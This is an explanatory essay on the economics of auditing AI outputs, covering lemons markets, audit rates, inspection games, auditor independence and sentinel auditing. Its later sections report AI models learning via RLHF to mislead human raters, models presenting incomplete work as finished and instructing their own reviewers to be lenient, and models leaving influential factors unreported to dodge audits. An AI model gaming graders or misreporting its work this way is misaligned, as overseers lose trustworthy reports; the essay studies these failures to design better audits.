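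A higher testing fee can help good suppliers, as a variant of the worked example shows. Suppose the example grader tests work only when a supplier pays for it, and work that fails or goes untested sells for 2. With a fee of 1, everyone takes the test, because even bad work has a 20% chance of passing. Work that passes then sells for 9.03, and good suppliers average 7.82 after the fee. With a fee of 1.65, bad suppliers no longer find a 20% chance of passing worth paying for, so only good suppliers take the test. Work that passes then sells for 10, and good suppliers average 8.11 after the fee. The test still makes mistakes, but the fee separates the two kinds of supplier because good work is much more likely to pass.

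*Imperfect certification in a Bertrand duopoly* (2019) models two competing firms with differentiated products and finds that separation is possible even with a free test. This result depends on how each firm's price responds to the other's. The paper also finds that a welfare-maximising certifier chooses a cheap test with few false negatives, which for a quality label presumably means that few good products fail. That fits the worked example, where false alarms do so much damage.

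A buyer can also test after the sale and hold the seller liable for a bad result. Heinkel (1981), in *Uncertain Product Quality*, studied how large the liability should be, what confidence level the test should have to reach and how much noise it should contain, and found that minimising the noise doesn't necessarily maximise welfare. In the worked example a more accurate grader always helps good suppliers, so Heinkel's result must depend on something the example leaves out, most likely the way liability changes sellers' incentives.

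The theory also has to account for who runs the test. A buyer who doesn't have to pay for rejected work has a reason to reject good work, especially if the buyer can keep it. *Quality Inspection, Adverse Selection and Trade in Perishable Commodities* (Dimitri and Lichtenberg, 2002) describes a similar problem in the American fruit trade of the early 1900s. Growers shipped fruit across the country, and merchants reported its condition on arrival. In the model, merchants who face no independent check always report the lowest quality, so growers ship only poor fruit and sell the best locally for less than it would be worth elsewhere.

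Independent inspection, either before shipping or on arrival, reduces this problem. In the model, sellers prefer inspection before shipping and buyers prefer it on arrival. The United States set up both kinds and financed them largely through industry fees, which suggests that traders found them worth the cost. The model assumes that inspectors make no mistakes and that fruit spoils by chance, not through carelessness. A developer who rejects annotators' work could similarly let them appeal to an independent reviewer.

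Stahl and Strausz (2017) compare certificates that buyers pay for with those that sellers pay for, and find that a certifier earns more by selling to sellers, which also makes the market more transparent. In related work based on car-parts procurement, they explain that when a buyer demands a certificate, it serves as a costly way to inspect the seller's claim. An audit of purchased AI work usually serves the same purpose. A developer who pays for an outside certificate is in the seller's position, and a certifier who bent the results to please paying developers would destroy the gain in transparency.

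Buyers may also be unable to tell good auditors from bad ones. *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) models a government that wants AI companies audited but can't see how good the auditors are. Good auditing costs more, so a flat payment to every auditor favours the bad ones. Paying auditors for each unsafe company they catch can also fail. If companies behave safely whenever a good auditor is watching, good auditors have nothing to catch and earn nothing. Bova et al. recommend paying all auditors except those found to have missed unsafe behaviour they should have caught. This requires the government to discover some of the misses, so it still has to monitor the companies.

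### Warranties, reputation and disclosure

Akerlof listed several institutions that reduce uncertainty about quality, including guarantees, brand names, chains and professional licences. A guarantee shifts the risk from the buyer to the seller. It can also separate good suppliers from bad ones if enough failures are discovered.

Suppose that good suppliers in the worked example sell at 10 and promise a full refund for bad work. A bad supplier who makes the same promise keeps 10 × (1 − *d*) on average, where *d* is the share of bad work that buyers detect and prove. Without the promise, the bad supplier gets 2, so the promise deters bad suppliers only if *d* is at least 80%. If buyers complain about only 10% of defects, a bad supplier keeps 9 and will make the promise too. Promising more than a full refund would deter bad suppliers at lower detection rates, but each false claim would then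 cost good suppliers more.

*The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) analyses how repeat purchases can hold suppliers to their promises. A supplier has a reason to keep quality high if the future profit from returning customers is worth more than the gain from cheating them once. This works only if buyers eventually find out about bad quality and can trace it to the supplier. Anonymous annotators who can open a new account after a bad month have little reputation to lose.

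An audit can supply the missing record if the developer keeps results by supplier. In the worked example, each supplier's work is either all good or all bad. If the developer uses the example grader to review four pieces from each supplier and drops any supplier with at least two flags, it removes about 97% of the bad suppliers and only 0.5% of the good ones. This takes four reviews per supplier, however much the supplier delivers, whereas rejecting single pieces requires reviewing 15% of all work. The method saves fewer reviews when suppliers are more alike. Telling a supplier with a 2% defect rate from one with a 10% rate takes roughly 150 reviews of each, with the usual 5% risk of rejecting the better supplier and 10% risk of accepting the worse one.

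Disclosure could reveal quality to buyers without any inspection. If sellers can prove their quality at no cost, the best ones do so, then the next best, and eventually buyers assume that any seller who stays silent has poor quality. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that disclosure often remains incomplete because sellers disclose selectively, make bad news hard to find or make their products hard to compare. AI developers can similarly publish the benchmarks on which they do well and say little about the others.

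Requiring disclosure helps in some markets. Restaurants improved hygiene when they had to display their grades. But public report cards for healthcare providers also encouraged them to select their patients, which improves the published figures without improving care. A vendor who knows an audit counts defects per output could similarly improve its figures by declining difficult jobs.

### An experiment with lemons among AI systems

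Erlei and colleagues tested how people choose among AI systems of unknown quality. Each of the 330 participants made 30 decisions, ten on whether a skin image showed cancer, ten on whether to approve a loan and ten on whether a hotel review was genuine. For each decision, they could answer themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time, and bad ones, or "lemons", about 15% of the time. The researchers expected people working alone to be right about 55% of the time. The systems changed after every decision, so none could build a reputation.

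Three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons. Some participants saw only the systems' names, and others also saw an accuracy score. All the good systems had high scores, but so did a third of the lemons, whose training data was poor. A last group of 30 people faced nine lemons and saw both the accuracy score and the quality of the training data, which together were enough to identify the one good system with certainty.

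| Lemons among the ten systems | Expected accuracy of a randomly chosen system | Expected accuracy of a system with a high score | Decisions that participants delegated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 67.5% | 81% | 60% |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 48% |
| 9 | 22.5% | 34% | 33% |

(The last column combines participants who saw only names with those who also saw accuracy scores, because the scores had no significant effect on how often people delegated.)

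People delegated less when there were more lemons, as the theory predicts, but they didn't adjust nearly enough. With nine lemons, they should have delegated almost nothing unless they could identify the good system, yet they delegated a third of their decisions. With three lemons, they delegated too little. They learned slowly, even though they found out after every decision whether it was right.

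The accuracy scores, though an imperfect signal of quality, improved the choice of system. Participants who saw them got about 1.2 more decisions right out of ten with three lemons and 0.8 more with six. With nine lemons, the improvement was small and not statistically significant. Similarly, an imperfect grader in the worked example is no longer enough once good work is scarce.

Under full disclosure, people who could identify a system that was right 90% of the time used it for only 57.7% of their decisions. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust as possible reasons. Showing customers which product is good may therefore not be enough to bring them back to it.

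The experiment supports the theory's claims about buyers' choices, but it doesn't test whether lemons drive good suppliers out, because the price was fixed and sellers couldn't enter, leave or change what they offered. The disclosed information was also honest and free, and the lemons were unusually bad, answering these yes-or-no questions correctly far less often than a coin toss would. If real buyers react as weakly as these participants did, prices may fall more slowly than Akerlof's argument implies, keeping both good and bad suppliers in the market longer.

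### When buyers stop inspecting

In the worked example, the buyer chose an audit fraction and kept to it. Cao (2026), in *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection*, asks when buyers would inspect at all. Cao's model has two kinds of producer. One relies on years of human learning, and the other relies mainly on generative AI, which costs far less. Buyers value the first producer's work more but can't easily tell it from the second's.

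A buyer inspects when

*g* × Δ*q* ≥ *c*,

where *g* measures how well inspection separates the two kinds of work on a scale from 0 to 1, Δ*q* is the difference in their value and *c* is the cost of checking one piece. As AI-generated work comes to resemble expert work more closely, *g* falls. Once the left side is smaller than the cost, buyers stop checking and pay everyone the average value. Producers with high costs then leave, as in the lemons argument.

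This short formula leaves out the mix of work, which Cao includes in the full version of the model, so it can greatly overstate what a review is worth. In the worked example, Δ*q* is 8. With the example grader's Youden's index of 0.77 as *g*, the formula justifies a review that costs up to 6.2. A review benefits the buyer only when it prevents an overpayment. At a price of 6.8, with 60% good work, that benefit averages about 1.48 per review. If 98% of the work is good, it is only 0.12, because there is little bad work to catch. If all the good suppliers have left, it is zero, because the price has already fallen to the value of bad work. Buyers therefore have little reason to inspect while quality is high or after it has collapsed.

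Cao sorts examples from several fields by how far checking has declined. Doctors still review AI-drafted clinical documents because mistakes can harm patients. Courts have punished lawyers for invented citations, so checking is worth the effort for them. In academic publishing and software security, the volume of submissions has started to overwhelm reviewers. About 20% of the vulnerability reports sent to the open-source project cURL in 2025 were AI-generated, and only about 5% of all reports were valid. Its maintainer considered ending cash rewards for reports. Checking has declined most on content platforms such as YouTube, which requires labels on some AI-generated videos but doesn't pay less for them.

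These cases fit the model's claim that checking becomes harder to sustain as the volume of low-effort work grows, but they are weaker evidence for the rest of the argument. Of 300 submissions examined from ICLR, a machine learning conference, at least 50 contained invented citations that three to five reviewers had missed. Those reviewers did inspect the papers, so the case is evidence of reviewers failing to detect problems as much as of a decision not to check. Bug bounties normally pay only for confirmed reports, so cURL's problem was the effort of checking, not a single price for good and bad work. None of the cases measures whether skilled producers left because buyers had stopped distinguishing them from less skilled ones, and Cao doesn't estimate the model from data.

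The model also assumes that work based on human learning is worth more to the buyer. Cao accepts that replacing the more expensive producers may be efficient if AI work is as good and nothing else depends on the human skill. A developer who buys labels or code should therefore audit whether the work meets the written standard, rather than guess who or what produced it, unless the work's origin affects its value. For example, if a developer buys human judgements to test an automated grader, labels that an annotator copied from a similar model would share many of the grader's mistakes and make the grader look better than it is.

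## When producers and reviewers respond to the audit

The suppliers in the lemons example did either good or bad work and could decide only whether to stay in the market. Most producers can also decide how much care to take. When nobody can see that care, a producer may skip it and deliver worse work, which economists call moral hazard. Reviewers have the same choice, since nobody watches them read. An audit can therefore raise or lower the defect rate it measures, depending on how the people involved are paid.

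### The audit rate that makes care pay

Suppose a producer earns 10 for each accepted piece of work. A piece is sound if the producer takes care, which costs 2, and defective otherwise. The developer reviews a random fraction *f* of the work. If the grader flags a piece, the producer loses the payment and also pays a penalty of 10, so a flag costs the producer 20 in total.

A careful producer loses the stake with probability *f* × (1 − specificity), and a careless one with probability *f* × sensitivity. Care lowers the chance of losing it by the difference between the two, so care pays if

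*f* × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × (payment + penalty) ≥ cost of care.

With a perfect grader, the developer has to review 10% of the work. With the example grader, which has a Youden's index of 0.77, the developer has to review 13%. The last column of the table uses a sensitivity of 30%, close to that of the physicians who checked AI-drafted messages.

| Payment plus penalty | Perfect grader | Example grader | Sensitivity 30%, specificity 97% |
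| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 (no penalty) | 20% | 26% | 74% |
| 20 | 10% | 13% | 37% |
| 50 | 4% | 5.2% | 15% |
| 260 | 0.8% | 1% | 2.8% |

In the running example, a 1% audit gives producers a reason to take care only if they stand to lose 260, which means a penalty of 25 times the payment. False alarms then cost a careful producer about 0.08 per piece on average, the same as under the 13% audit with its smaller penalty. But under the 1% audit, the producer loses 260 on each of three sound pieces in 10,000. A small contractor might refuse those terms, or might be unable to pay, in which case the penalty wouldn't deter it.

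Care also rarely decides the result by itself. If it lowers the chance of a defect from 10% to 2%, the left side of the condition shrinks to 8% of its former size. With 20 at stake and the example grader, the condition then fails even if every piece is reviewed. At an audit fraction of 13%, the stake would have to be about 250 to meet it. Judging such producers on their record over many pieces is probably better, because a single defect is weak evidence of whether they were careful.

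### When the auditor can't commit to a rate

The condition assumes that the developer announces an audit rate and sticks to it. Without that commitment, the two sides play what game theorists call an inspection game. If every producer takes care, reviewers find nothing wrong and the developer is tempted to stop paying for reviews. Once the reviews stop, producers have no reason to take care, and reviewing becomes worthwhile again.

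Suppose the grader is perfect, each review costs 0.5, and defective work is worth nothing, so rejecting a bad piece saves the developer the payment of 10. Suppose also that the penalty goes to someone other than the developer. In the only equilibrium, both sides are indifferent. Producers are indifferent between careful and careless work when the developer reviews 10% of the work. The developer is indifferent between reviewing and not reviewing when 5% of the work is careless, because a review then saves 0.5 on average, which equals its cost.

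Each side's behaviour therefore depends on the other side's payoffs. Doubling the penalty to 20 lowers the audit rate from 10% to 6.7%, but the share of careless work stays at 5% because the developer responds to the higher penalty by reviewing less. Halving the cost of a review halves the share of careless work and does not change the audit rate.

In the equilibrium, the developer loses 0.5 per piece, whether by reviewing it or by risking paying for bad work. A developer who could credibly commit to reviewing 11% of pieces would get careful work every time and spend only 0.055 per piece. But those reviews would find no defects month after month, so the review budget would look like an easy saving. It would help to fix the rate in a contract, or to put someone who gains nothing from cutting reviews in charge of the budget and the random draw.

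### Auditing people who report on their own work

Producers sometimes supply part of the evidence, such as statements about how good their work is or how thoroughly they tested it, and these statements can be false. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) study this kind of misreporting in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*. One of their examples is a US benefit programme for people with less than $2,000 in countable assets, where the agency can check only some of the claims.

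In their model, the auditor commits to an audit probability for each possible claim, and an audit always exposes a lie. Someone who makes a false claim can expect

payment for the claim − audit probability × penalty.

People lie if they expect to gain more from a false claim than from the truth. Auditing one tempting claim much more heavily than another moves liars to the second, so the best policies make false claims almost equally unattractive. Claims with larger rewards need more audits unless their penalties are also higher, and claims with rewards too small to tempt anyone need none.

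Their smallest example has two equal groups, one entitled to 1 and the other to 2, with a penalty of 4 for falsely claiming 2. Someone entitled to 1 can expect 2 − 4*p* from lying, where *p* is the audit probability, and receives 1 from being honest, so the two options are equal when *p* is 25%. If the auditor chooses exactly 25%, everyone entitled to 1 may still lie, and the auditor's benefit could be as low as 0.25 per person. Just above 25%, everyone is honest and the benefit is nearly 1.875. The 13% in the earlier example is the same kind of threshold, so a sensible developer would stay a little above it.

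Liars can also overwhelm a fixed number of audits. Suppose the example has 1,000 people and the auditor has a budget for 200 audits, all aimed at claims of 2. If everyone is honest, 500 people claim 2, 40% of them are audited, and lying isn't worth the risk. If everyone claims 2, only 20% are audited, and lying is worth the risk. Either outcome, once reached, sustains itself. Das and colleagues prove that no audit rule can eliminate the second outcome until the budget exceeds a threshold, which is 250 audits in this example. A review team with a fixed headcount could be overwhelmed in the same way when the volume of work doubles.

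They also find that higher penalties and cheaper audits never hurt an auditor who can commit to an audit policy, since a higher penalty deters as well with fewer audits. Virginia, for example, charges drivers who evade a toll the toll itself plus a fee of up to $100. On a $5 toll with the full fee, catching about 5% of evaders is enough to make evasion unprofitable on average. When each audit has a cost, adjusting the audit rates after seeing the claims is no better than fixing them in advance, as long as penalties don't rise proportionally faster than payments. These results are theoretical and assume that everyone knows the rules and that audits are free of errors.

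### Road audits in Indonesia

Real audits often fall short of this because detection doesn't reliably lead to punishment. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) ran a randomised experiment in 608 Indonesian villages, each about to build a road with public money. Government auditors normally checked about 4% of such projects. After the money had been awarded but before construction began, officials in randomly chosen villages learned that auditors would certainly check theirs.

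To measure theft, engineers dug core samples from the finished roads to estimate the materials used, and the team surveyed suppliers about prices and villagers about the wages they had received. The missing spending was the gap between the resulting cost estimate and the village's own accounts. It averaged about 28% of road spending in villages without the extra audits and 19% in villages with them. Olken puts the reduction at about eight percentage points across several analyses, although one analysis of the road alone gives a statistically insignificant 4.8 points. The two percentages are less certain than the difference between them because they depend on assumptions about how much material builders normally lose.

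Missing spending seems to have fallen because of the threat of an audit. It fell by about the same amount in villages that auditors visited both during and after construction as in villages they visited only afterwards. The working-paper version of *Monitoring Corruption* concludes that the reduction was more than large enough to make the audits cost-effective.

Still, a 25-fold increase in the audit rate removed only about 30% of the missing money. In the condition for care, *f* can't go above 1, so the remaining theft must come from weak detection or weak consequences. The auditors were reasonably good at noticing trouble. Villages whose paperwork they scored one standard deviation better had 5.5 points less missing spending. They reported problems in 90% of villages, but these were mostly broken procedures, such as a badly kept expenditure ledger (50%) or faulty tendering (38%). Little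 of this could prove theft in court, and prosecutions of village officials were rare. The main sanction was that auditors read their findings aloud at a public village meeting.

For a developer, the sensitivity in the condition is therefore the share of bad work that leads to a consequence. If the grader catches 80% of defects but the producer successfully disputes half of those verdicts, the effective sensitivity is 40%.

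Officials also cheated where checking was hardest. Prices of sand and gravel are easy to verify, and the villages reported them almost exactly. All the missing money came from overstated quantities. Under the audits, project officials gave more of the jobs to their relatives, which suggests that they replaced one kind of benefit with another. Similarly, an audit of AI outputs that checks citations but never reasoning might move defects from the citations to the reasoning.

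Olken also tested whether villagers could do the monitoring. Sending out hundreds of invitations raised attendance by about 40% at the meetings where officials accounted for the money, but had no measurable effect on total missing spending. It did reduce missing wages, which villagers had a personal reason to watch. Anonymous comment forms helped only when schools distributed them, bypassing the village government. Users of AI outputs may likewise report only the defects that affect them personally.

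### When the audited party chooses the auditor

In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants with high pollution potential had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. The safeguards were strict on paper. Auditors could lose their licence for inaccurate reports, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and an audit often cost less than taking the readings would have, so some auditors were presumably making the readings up.

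Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement over two years. They randomised 473 plants, of which 233 entered the new system, according to 3ie, an organisation that helped fund the study. The new system changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
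- A central fund paid auditors a flat fee that covered the cost of measurement and left a modest profit.
- Independent technicians repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Everyone knew the 20% figure, but the visits were unannounced.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the technicians'.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. The false readings were often just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. The new system cut false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

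The plants responded too, cutting their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which fits the regulator's practice of keeping its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. In terms of the earlier condition, better reviewing improved the work itself because higher sensitivity made it worthwhile for plants to take care.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every treated plant got all four, though Duflo and colleagues have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped in the second year. A developer who wants to copy the system should probably copy all of it. The cheapest part is stopping producers from choosing their own reviewers, whether the producer is a product team that picks colleagues to grade its model or a vendor that pays for its own evaluation.

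### Second reviews that share the first review's bias

The US food-benefit programme, SNAP, had the opposite weakness. It had an independent second review, but the states being judged controlled much of what the second reviewers saw. Each state reviews a random sample of its own cases to check whether households received the right amount. Federal staff then re-review part of that sample, and a regression uses their findings to adjust the state's error rate. This is the same weighted estimate used earlier to combine human and automated grades, with state reviewers in place of the automated grader, so the official rate is only as accurate as the federal verdicts.

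States had reason to report few errors, because high error rates could bring financial penalties and low rates could bring bonuses. In 2015, the Agriculture Department's inspector general reported that states were using consultants and internal committees to re-examine cases in which a reviewer had found an error, looking for ways to remove or reduce the error before reporting it. They did not re-examine cases without errors in this way. Federal staff worked largely from the states' own case records, so they could easily confirm a result that the state had already changed to remove or reduce an error.

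If state reviewers hide half of all errors in a way that federal staff can't detect, both rates are half what they should be, and so is the official rate, whatever weight is used. The department found data problems in most states and published no national payment error rate for fiscal years 2015 and 2016. It tightened the review rules and retrained reviewers, and in 2018 Congress abolished the bonuses for accuracy. Some states paid to settle federal claims over their reporting, including Virginia and Wisconsin, which paid about $7 million each.

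The national rate was 3.66% for 2014, the last year before the gap, and 6.30% for 2017, the first year after it. More honest reporting probably explains much of the rise, but actual errors may also have increased. An AI developer can reduce the same risk by giving second reviewers the original output and its sources without the first reviewer's verdict or notes, and by applying any appeals process equally to outputs that passed and outputs that failed.

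### Models trained or selected on grades

An AI model can adapt to an audit without understanding it. If a developer keeps the outputs or model versions that a grader rates highly, the grader's mistakes affect which ones are kept.

Simple filtering with the example grader leaves a pool with a defect rate of only 0.4%, but the grader missed all 400 of the defects that remain. If it misses them at random, a second run would catch most of them. If it misses them because, for example, it can't recognise an invented citation, it will pass them every time, and running it again on the filtered pool would make the pool appear free of defects.

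Suppose the developer trains the model on the grader's verdicts, and the defects change until the grader catches only 40% of them. If the true defect rate stays at 2%, the passed pool contains 1,200 defects, or 1.2%. The share of outputs the grader flags falls from 4.5% to 3.7%. A developer who corrects that share using the grader's old sensitivity and specificity would estimate a defect rate of just under 1% and wrongly conclude that training had halved the defect rate.

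Choosing between model versions can go wrong in the same way:

| Version | True defect rate | Share of defects that the grader catches | Share of outputs flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2% | 80% | 4.5% |
| B | 3% | 40% | 4.1% |

Version B has 50% more defects than version A, but it gets the better grade. The more versions a developer compares, the more likely one of them happens to produce defects the grader can't detect.

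This also happens with human graders. In 2024, Wen and colleagues tested it in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly.) People with limited time judged answers to questions about long passages and solutions to programming problems. After the training, the models were no better at the tasks, but people accepted wrong answers about 24 percentage points more often on the reading questions and 18 points more often on the programming problems. Nobody had told the models to mislead anyone. Bowkis and colleagues expect the same to happen in alignment research.

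More recent evidence on AI reviewers is less systematic. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes its author's use of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, on large tasks that were hard to check. The models often skipped the difficult parts of a task, then presented it as finished with long lists of what they had done. A separate copy of the model, acting as reviewer, caught many of these problems but was sometimes persuaded by the write-up, occasionally even when it was instructed to look for that exact kind of cheating. Ratings from such reviewers could correlate poorly with real progress, partly because when a model cheated and overstated its results, it accomplished less but its work looked better.

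When the models launched their own reviewers, they sometimes gave them instructions that made the review less critical. Whatever the cause, the audited party was appointing its auditor, the same arrangement that failed in Gujarat. When asked directly, a model that had claimed to be finished would typically admit that it hadn't followed all the instructions. Adding "did you complete every part?" to an audit takes little effort, though the answers may become less reliable if models are trained on them.

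Redwood Research's account describes one person's experience on tasks near the limit of what the models could do. Its author expects much less of this behaviour in ordinary coding work. The author also estimated about a 70% chance that these particular behaviours would be greatly reduced within a year, but thought similar ones would very likely persist on work that even experts find hard to judge.

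A developer can protect the audit by not using its graders to train the model or choose between versions. The developer then needs one grader for improving the model and another for measuring it, preferably one that misses different defects. This separation weakens if the developer keeps choosing versions by the second grader's results. The developer also has to measure sensitivity again after each round of training, using defects from the new version, because older seeded items contain mistakes that training has since removed.

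### Audits aimed at what a model reports

Reviewing the outputs or claims that a model itself marks as important or doubtful can teach the model to leave them unmarked, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*.

In one setting, a model answers a question and then rates, from 0 to 1, how much each part of the input influenced its answer. In a hiring question, the parts might be the candidates' race, punctuality and experience. A verifier can test a part by changing it several times and measuring the share of changes that alter the answer. The model's penalty is the squared difference between its rating and that share. Because each test takes several extra calls to the model, the verifier can test only some parts.

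If the choice of parts doesn't depend on the ratings, honesty is the best policy. For a part with true influence *d*, tested with *n* changes, a rating of *r* loses on average

(*r* − *d*)² + *d*(1 − *d*)/*n*.

The second term is measurement noise, which the model can't influence, so the loss is smallest when the rating is honest.

The result changes if the verifier mostly tests the parts that the model rates highly. Suppose two parts each have a true influence of 0.5, and the verifier can test one of them with three changes. An honest model gets tested and loses 0.083 points on average, all from noise. A model that rates both parts at zero avoids the test and loses nothing.

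Zhang and colleagues calculated the best responses of an ideal score-maximising agent on 4,000 cases. When the chance of a test was proportional to the rating, the agent reported 63.1% of the parts truthfully and rated the rest at zero. When it received a bonus for each tested part it had rated above zero, the agent exaggerated instead, claiming an influence of about 0.39 for parts that had none. When the chance of a test did not depend on the ratings, the agent reported every part truthfully.

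Their remedy is to assign a small share of the tests without regard to the ratings, so that every part has some chance of being tested. Reserving 10% of the budget for this brought truthful reporting back to about 98%, and two other standard scoring rules gave the same result. The share needed depends on how noisy each test is. In the example with two parts, their formula requires 25% before honesty beats rating everything at zero, because a test with only three changes is noisy. With 12 changes per test, about 8% is enough.

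Real models followed these incentives only when the incentives were stated clearly. Five commercial models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families chose from a list of possible reports. When the list gave the expected reward for each report, the models switched almost completely between hiding and honesty as the audit rule changed. When they saw only a description of the rule and had to work out the best choice, they chose the honest report much less often, even under the rule that favoured it. Over repeated rounds with feedback, they hid somewhat more when tests followed their ratings. Current models probably wouldn't discover how to exploit the audit this way in ordinary use, though training on the scores might teach them to.

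These results are compatible with those of Das and colleagues, whose best audit rules also depend on what people report, because the two settings reward reports differently. In their model, a higher claim brings a higher payment, so auditing high claims more heavily removes the reason to lie. In the rating task, a high rating brings no payment and only attracts scrutiny. A developer should therefore aim extra reviews at claims that benefit the producer, such as "all tests pass", and be careful about aiming them at admissions, such as "I am unsure about this figure". If reviewers read every output that a model marks as uncertain and the model loses reward for each defect they find, training will favour a model that marks fewer outputs. Reviewing some confident outputs at random reduces that advantage, and removing the extra loss that comes from admitting doubt would reduce it further.

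### Reviewers who have good AI help

Reviewers also respond to how they are paid, and better AI assistance weakens their incentive to check. Suppose a reviewer sees an automated grade for each output and can either check it or accept it. If the grade is nearly always right, a reviewer who accepts everything looks nearly perfect. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, work out how much it costs to keep such a reviewer checking.

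In their model, the AI is wrong with probability *p*, and a reviewer who puts in effort *e*, on a scale from 0 to 1, corrects a wrong answer with a probability that rises with effort. In the simplest version that probability is *e* itself, and the effort costs the reviewer *e*²/2. If each correct final answer earns *R*, an extra unit of effort brings in *R* × *p*, because effort matters only when the AI is wrong. The reviewer therefore chooses *e* = *R* × *p*. To get an effort of 0.8, the developer has to pay 0.8/*p* per correct answer:

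| Share of AI answers that are wrong | Average pay per task, accuracy-based | Average pay per task, planted errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 3.8 | 0.64 |
| 3.3% (the example grader) | 24 | 0.64 |
| 0.5% | 160 | 0.64 |

The effort itself costs the reviewer only 0.32 per task. Yin and colleagues prove that more elaborate payment schemes have the same problem if they base pay only on the accuracy of the answers. If pay rises in proportion to accuracy, the cost grows at least as fast as 1/*p*. Nonlinear schemes might do better, but their cost still grows without limit as the AI improves. Random spot checks and checks for agreement with other reviewers don't help, because a reviewer who copies a very accurate AI passes both.

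The last column shows their remedy, which they call sentinel auditing. On a small random share of tasks, the developer seeds an error by making the AI give a wrong answer, and pays a bonus to reviewers who correct it. If 5% of tasks are sentinels and the bonus is 16, an extra unit of effort earns an average of 0.05 × 16, or 0.8, however good the AI is. Reviewers choose an effort of 0.8 and earn an average bonus of 0.64 per task. The developer also has to pay for making the sentinels and keep the planted errors out of the final product.

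The impossibility result holds only if pay can't go below zero. A developer who could charge reviewers 24 for each error they missed would create the same incentive as the middle row of the table, at a much lower average cost. But this brings back the problem of large, rare penalties, and few reviewers would accept a fine many times their pay for a task.

Yin and colleagues also combined sentinels with a rule for choosing which items people label. For a confidence interval of the same width, the combination cost about 80% less than the alternatives on a survey of voters and about 70% less on a protein dataset. They used real data but simulated the reviewers, whose effort followed the formulas above, and they assumed the developer knew those formulas. Nobody has yet shown that paying people this way increases their effort by close to the predicted amount.

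Like other seeded items, the planted errors have to resemble real ones and stay rare. If they are cruder, reviewers can earn the bonus by skimming for obvious mistakes and accepting everything else. If 2% of tasks have real defects, making 5% of tasks sentinels, each with a planted defect, raises the share of tasks with a defect to about 7%, so enough sentinels to motivate reviewers may be too many for measurement. Sensitivity is also measured while reviewers expect planted errors and a bonus for finding them, so a developer who stops planting errors should expect sensitivity to fall.

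## Turning audit results into decisions over time

An audit protects users only if a bad result changes what the developer does next. The developer can withhold the outputs, generate new ones, have people review everything, retrain the model or limit its use.

Withholding a batch prevents the harm but wastes its sound outputs, so replacing only the suspicious outputs is usually better. In the running example, the automated grader flags 4,540 of the month's 100,000 outputs, including 1,600 of the 2,000 defects. If 2% of the replacements were defective, they would add about 91 defects to the 400 that the grader missed, for a defect rate of 0.49%. But prompts that failed once may fail again. If half of the 1,600 prompts behind the flagged defects did, the rate would be at least 1.2%.

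Narrowing the model's use works when the defects are concentrated. Suppose questions about medication produce 5% of the outputs but 40% of the defects. If the model stops answering them, the defect rate falls from 2% to about 1.3%. In a sample of 1,000, the evidence for this concentration would be about eight defects in 50 medication outputs. The category that looks worst in a small sample is often not as bad as it looks, so the developer should confirm the pattern on a fresh sample.

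Retraining can remove the cause of the defects, but it takes longer, and the new model needs its own audit. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026), which deals with systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, points out that a threshold calibrated for one model provides no guarantee for the model that replaces it.

### How costs set the threshold

Suppose each defect that reaches a user costs the developer 50, each withheld output costs 2 in lost value and each review costs 1. Reviewers catch 80% of defects, and repairs are free. The average cost per output is then:

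| Defect rate | Release | Review everything | Withhold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.50 | 1.10 | 2.00 |
| 2% | 1.00 | 1.20 | 2.00 |
| 4% | 2.00 | 1.40 | 2.00 |
| 12% | 6.00 | 2.20 | 2.00 |

Releasing is cheapest below 2.5%, full review between 2.5% and 10%, and withholding above 10%. If the developer can't find enough reviewers for a full review, releasing is cheaper below 4% and withholding above 4%.

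The same costs help set the two risks of an acceptance plan. Wrongly withholding a month with a 2% defect rate loses 100,000, twice as much as wrongly releasing a month with a 5% rate, so a developer with these costs should worry more about wrong rejections. The textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans* similarly suggests a consumer's risk below the usual 10% when defects are costly, and a producer's risk below the usual 5% when rejecting good batches is costly.

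### Reviewing every rejected batch

Factories often respond to a rejected batch by inspecting all of it and replacing the defects. If every batch arrives with a defect rate *p* and the plan accepts a share *P* of them, the average defect rate after inspection is

*P* × *p* × (*N* − *n*)/*N*,

where *N* is the batch size and *n* the sample size. NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve* calls this the average outgoing quality. For batches of 10,000 outputs, error-free reviewers and the earlier plan, which reviews 132 outputs and allows three defects, it works out as follows:

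| Incoming defect rate | Batches rejected | Outgoing defect rate | Average reviews per batch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.49% | 177 |
| 1% | 4% | 0.94% | 569 |
| 2% | 27% | 1.44% | 2,815 |
| 2.2% | 33% | 1.45% | 3,400 |
| 3% | 56% | 1.30% | 5,670 |
| 5% | 90% | 0.49% | 9,020 |

The outgoing rate never exceeds about 1.5%, however bad the incoming batches are. Very bad batches come out nearly as clean as very good ones because reviewers read almost all of them.

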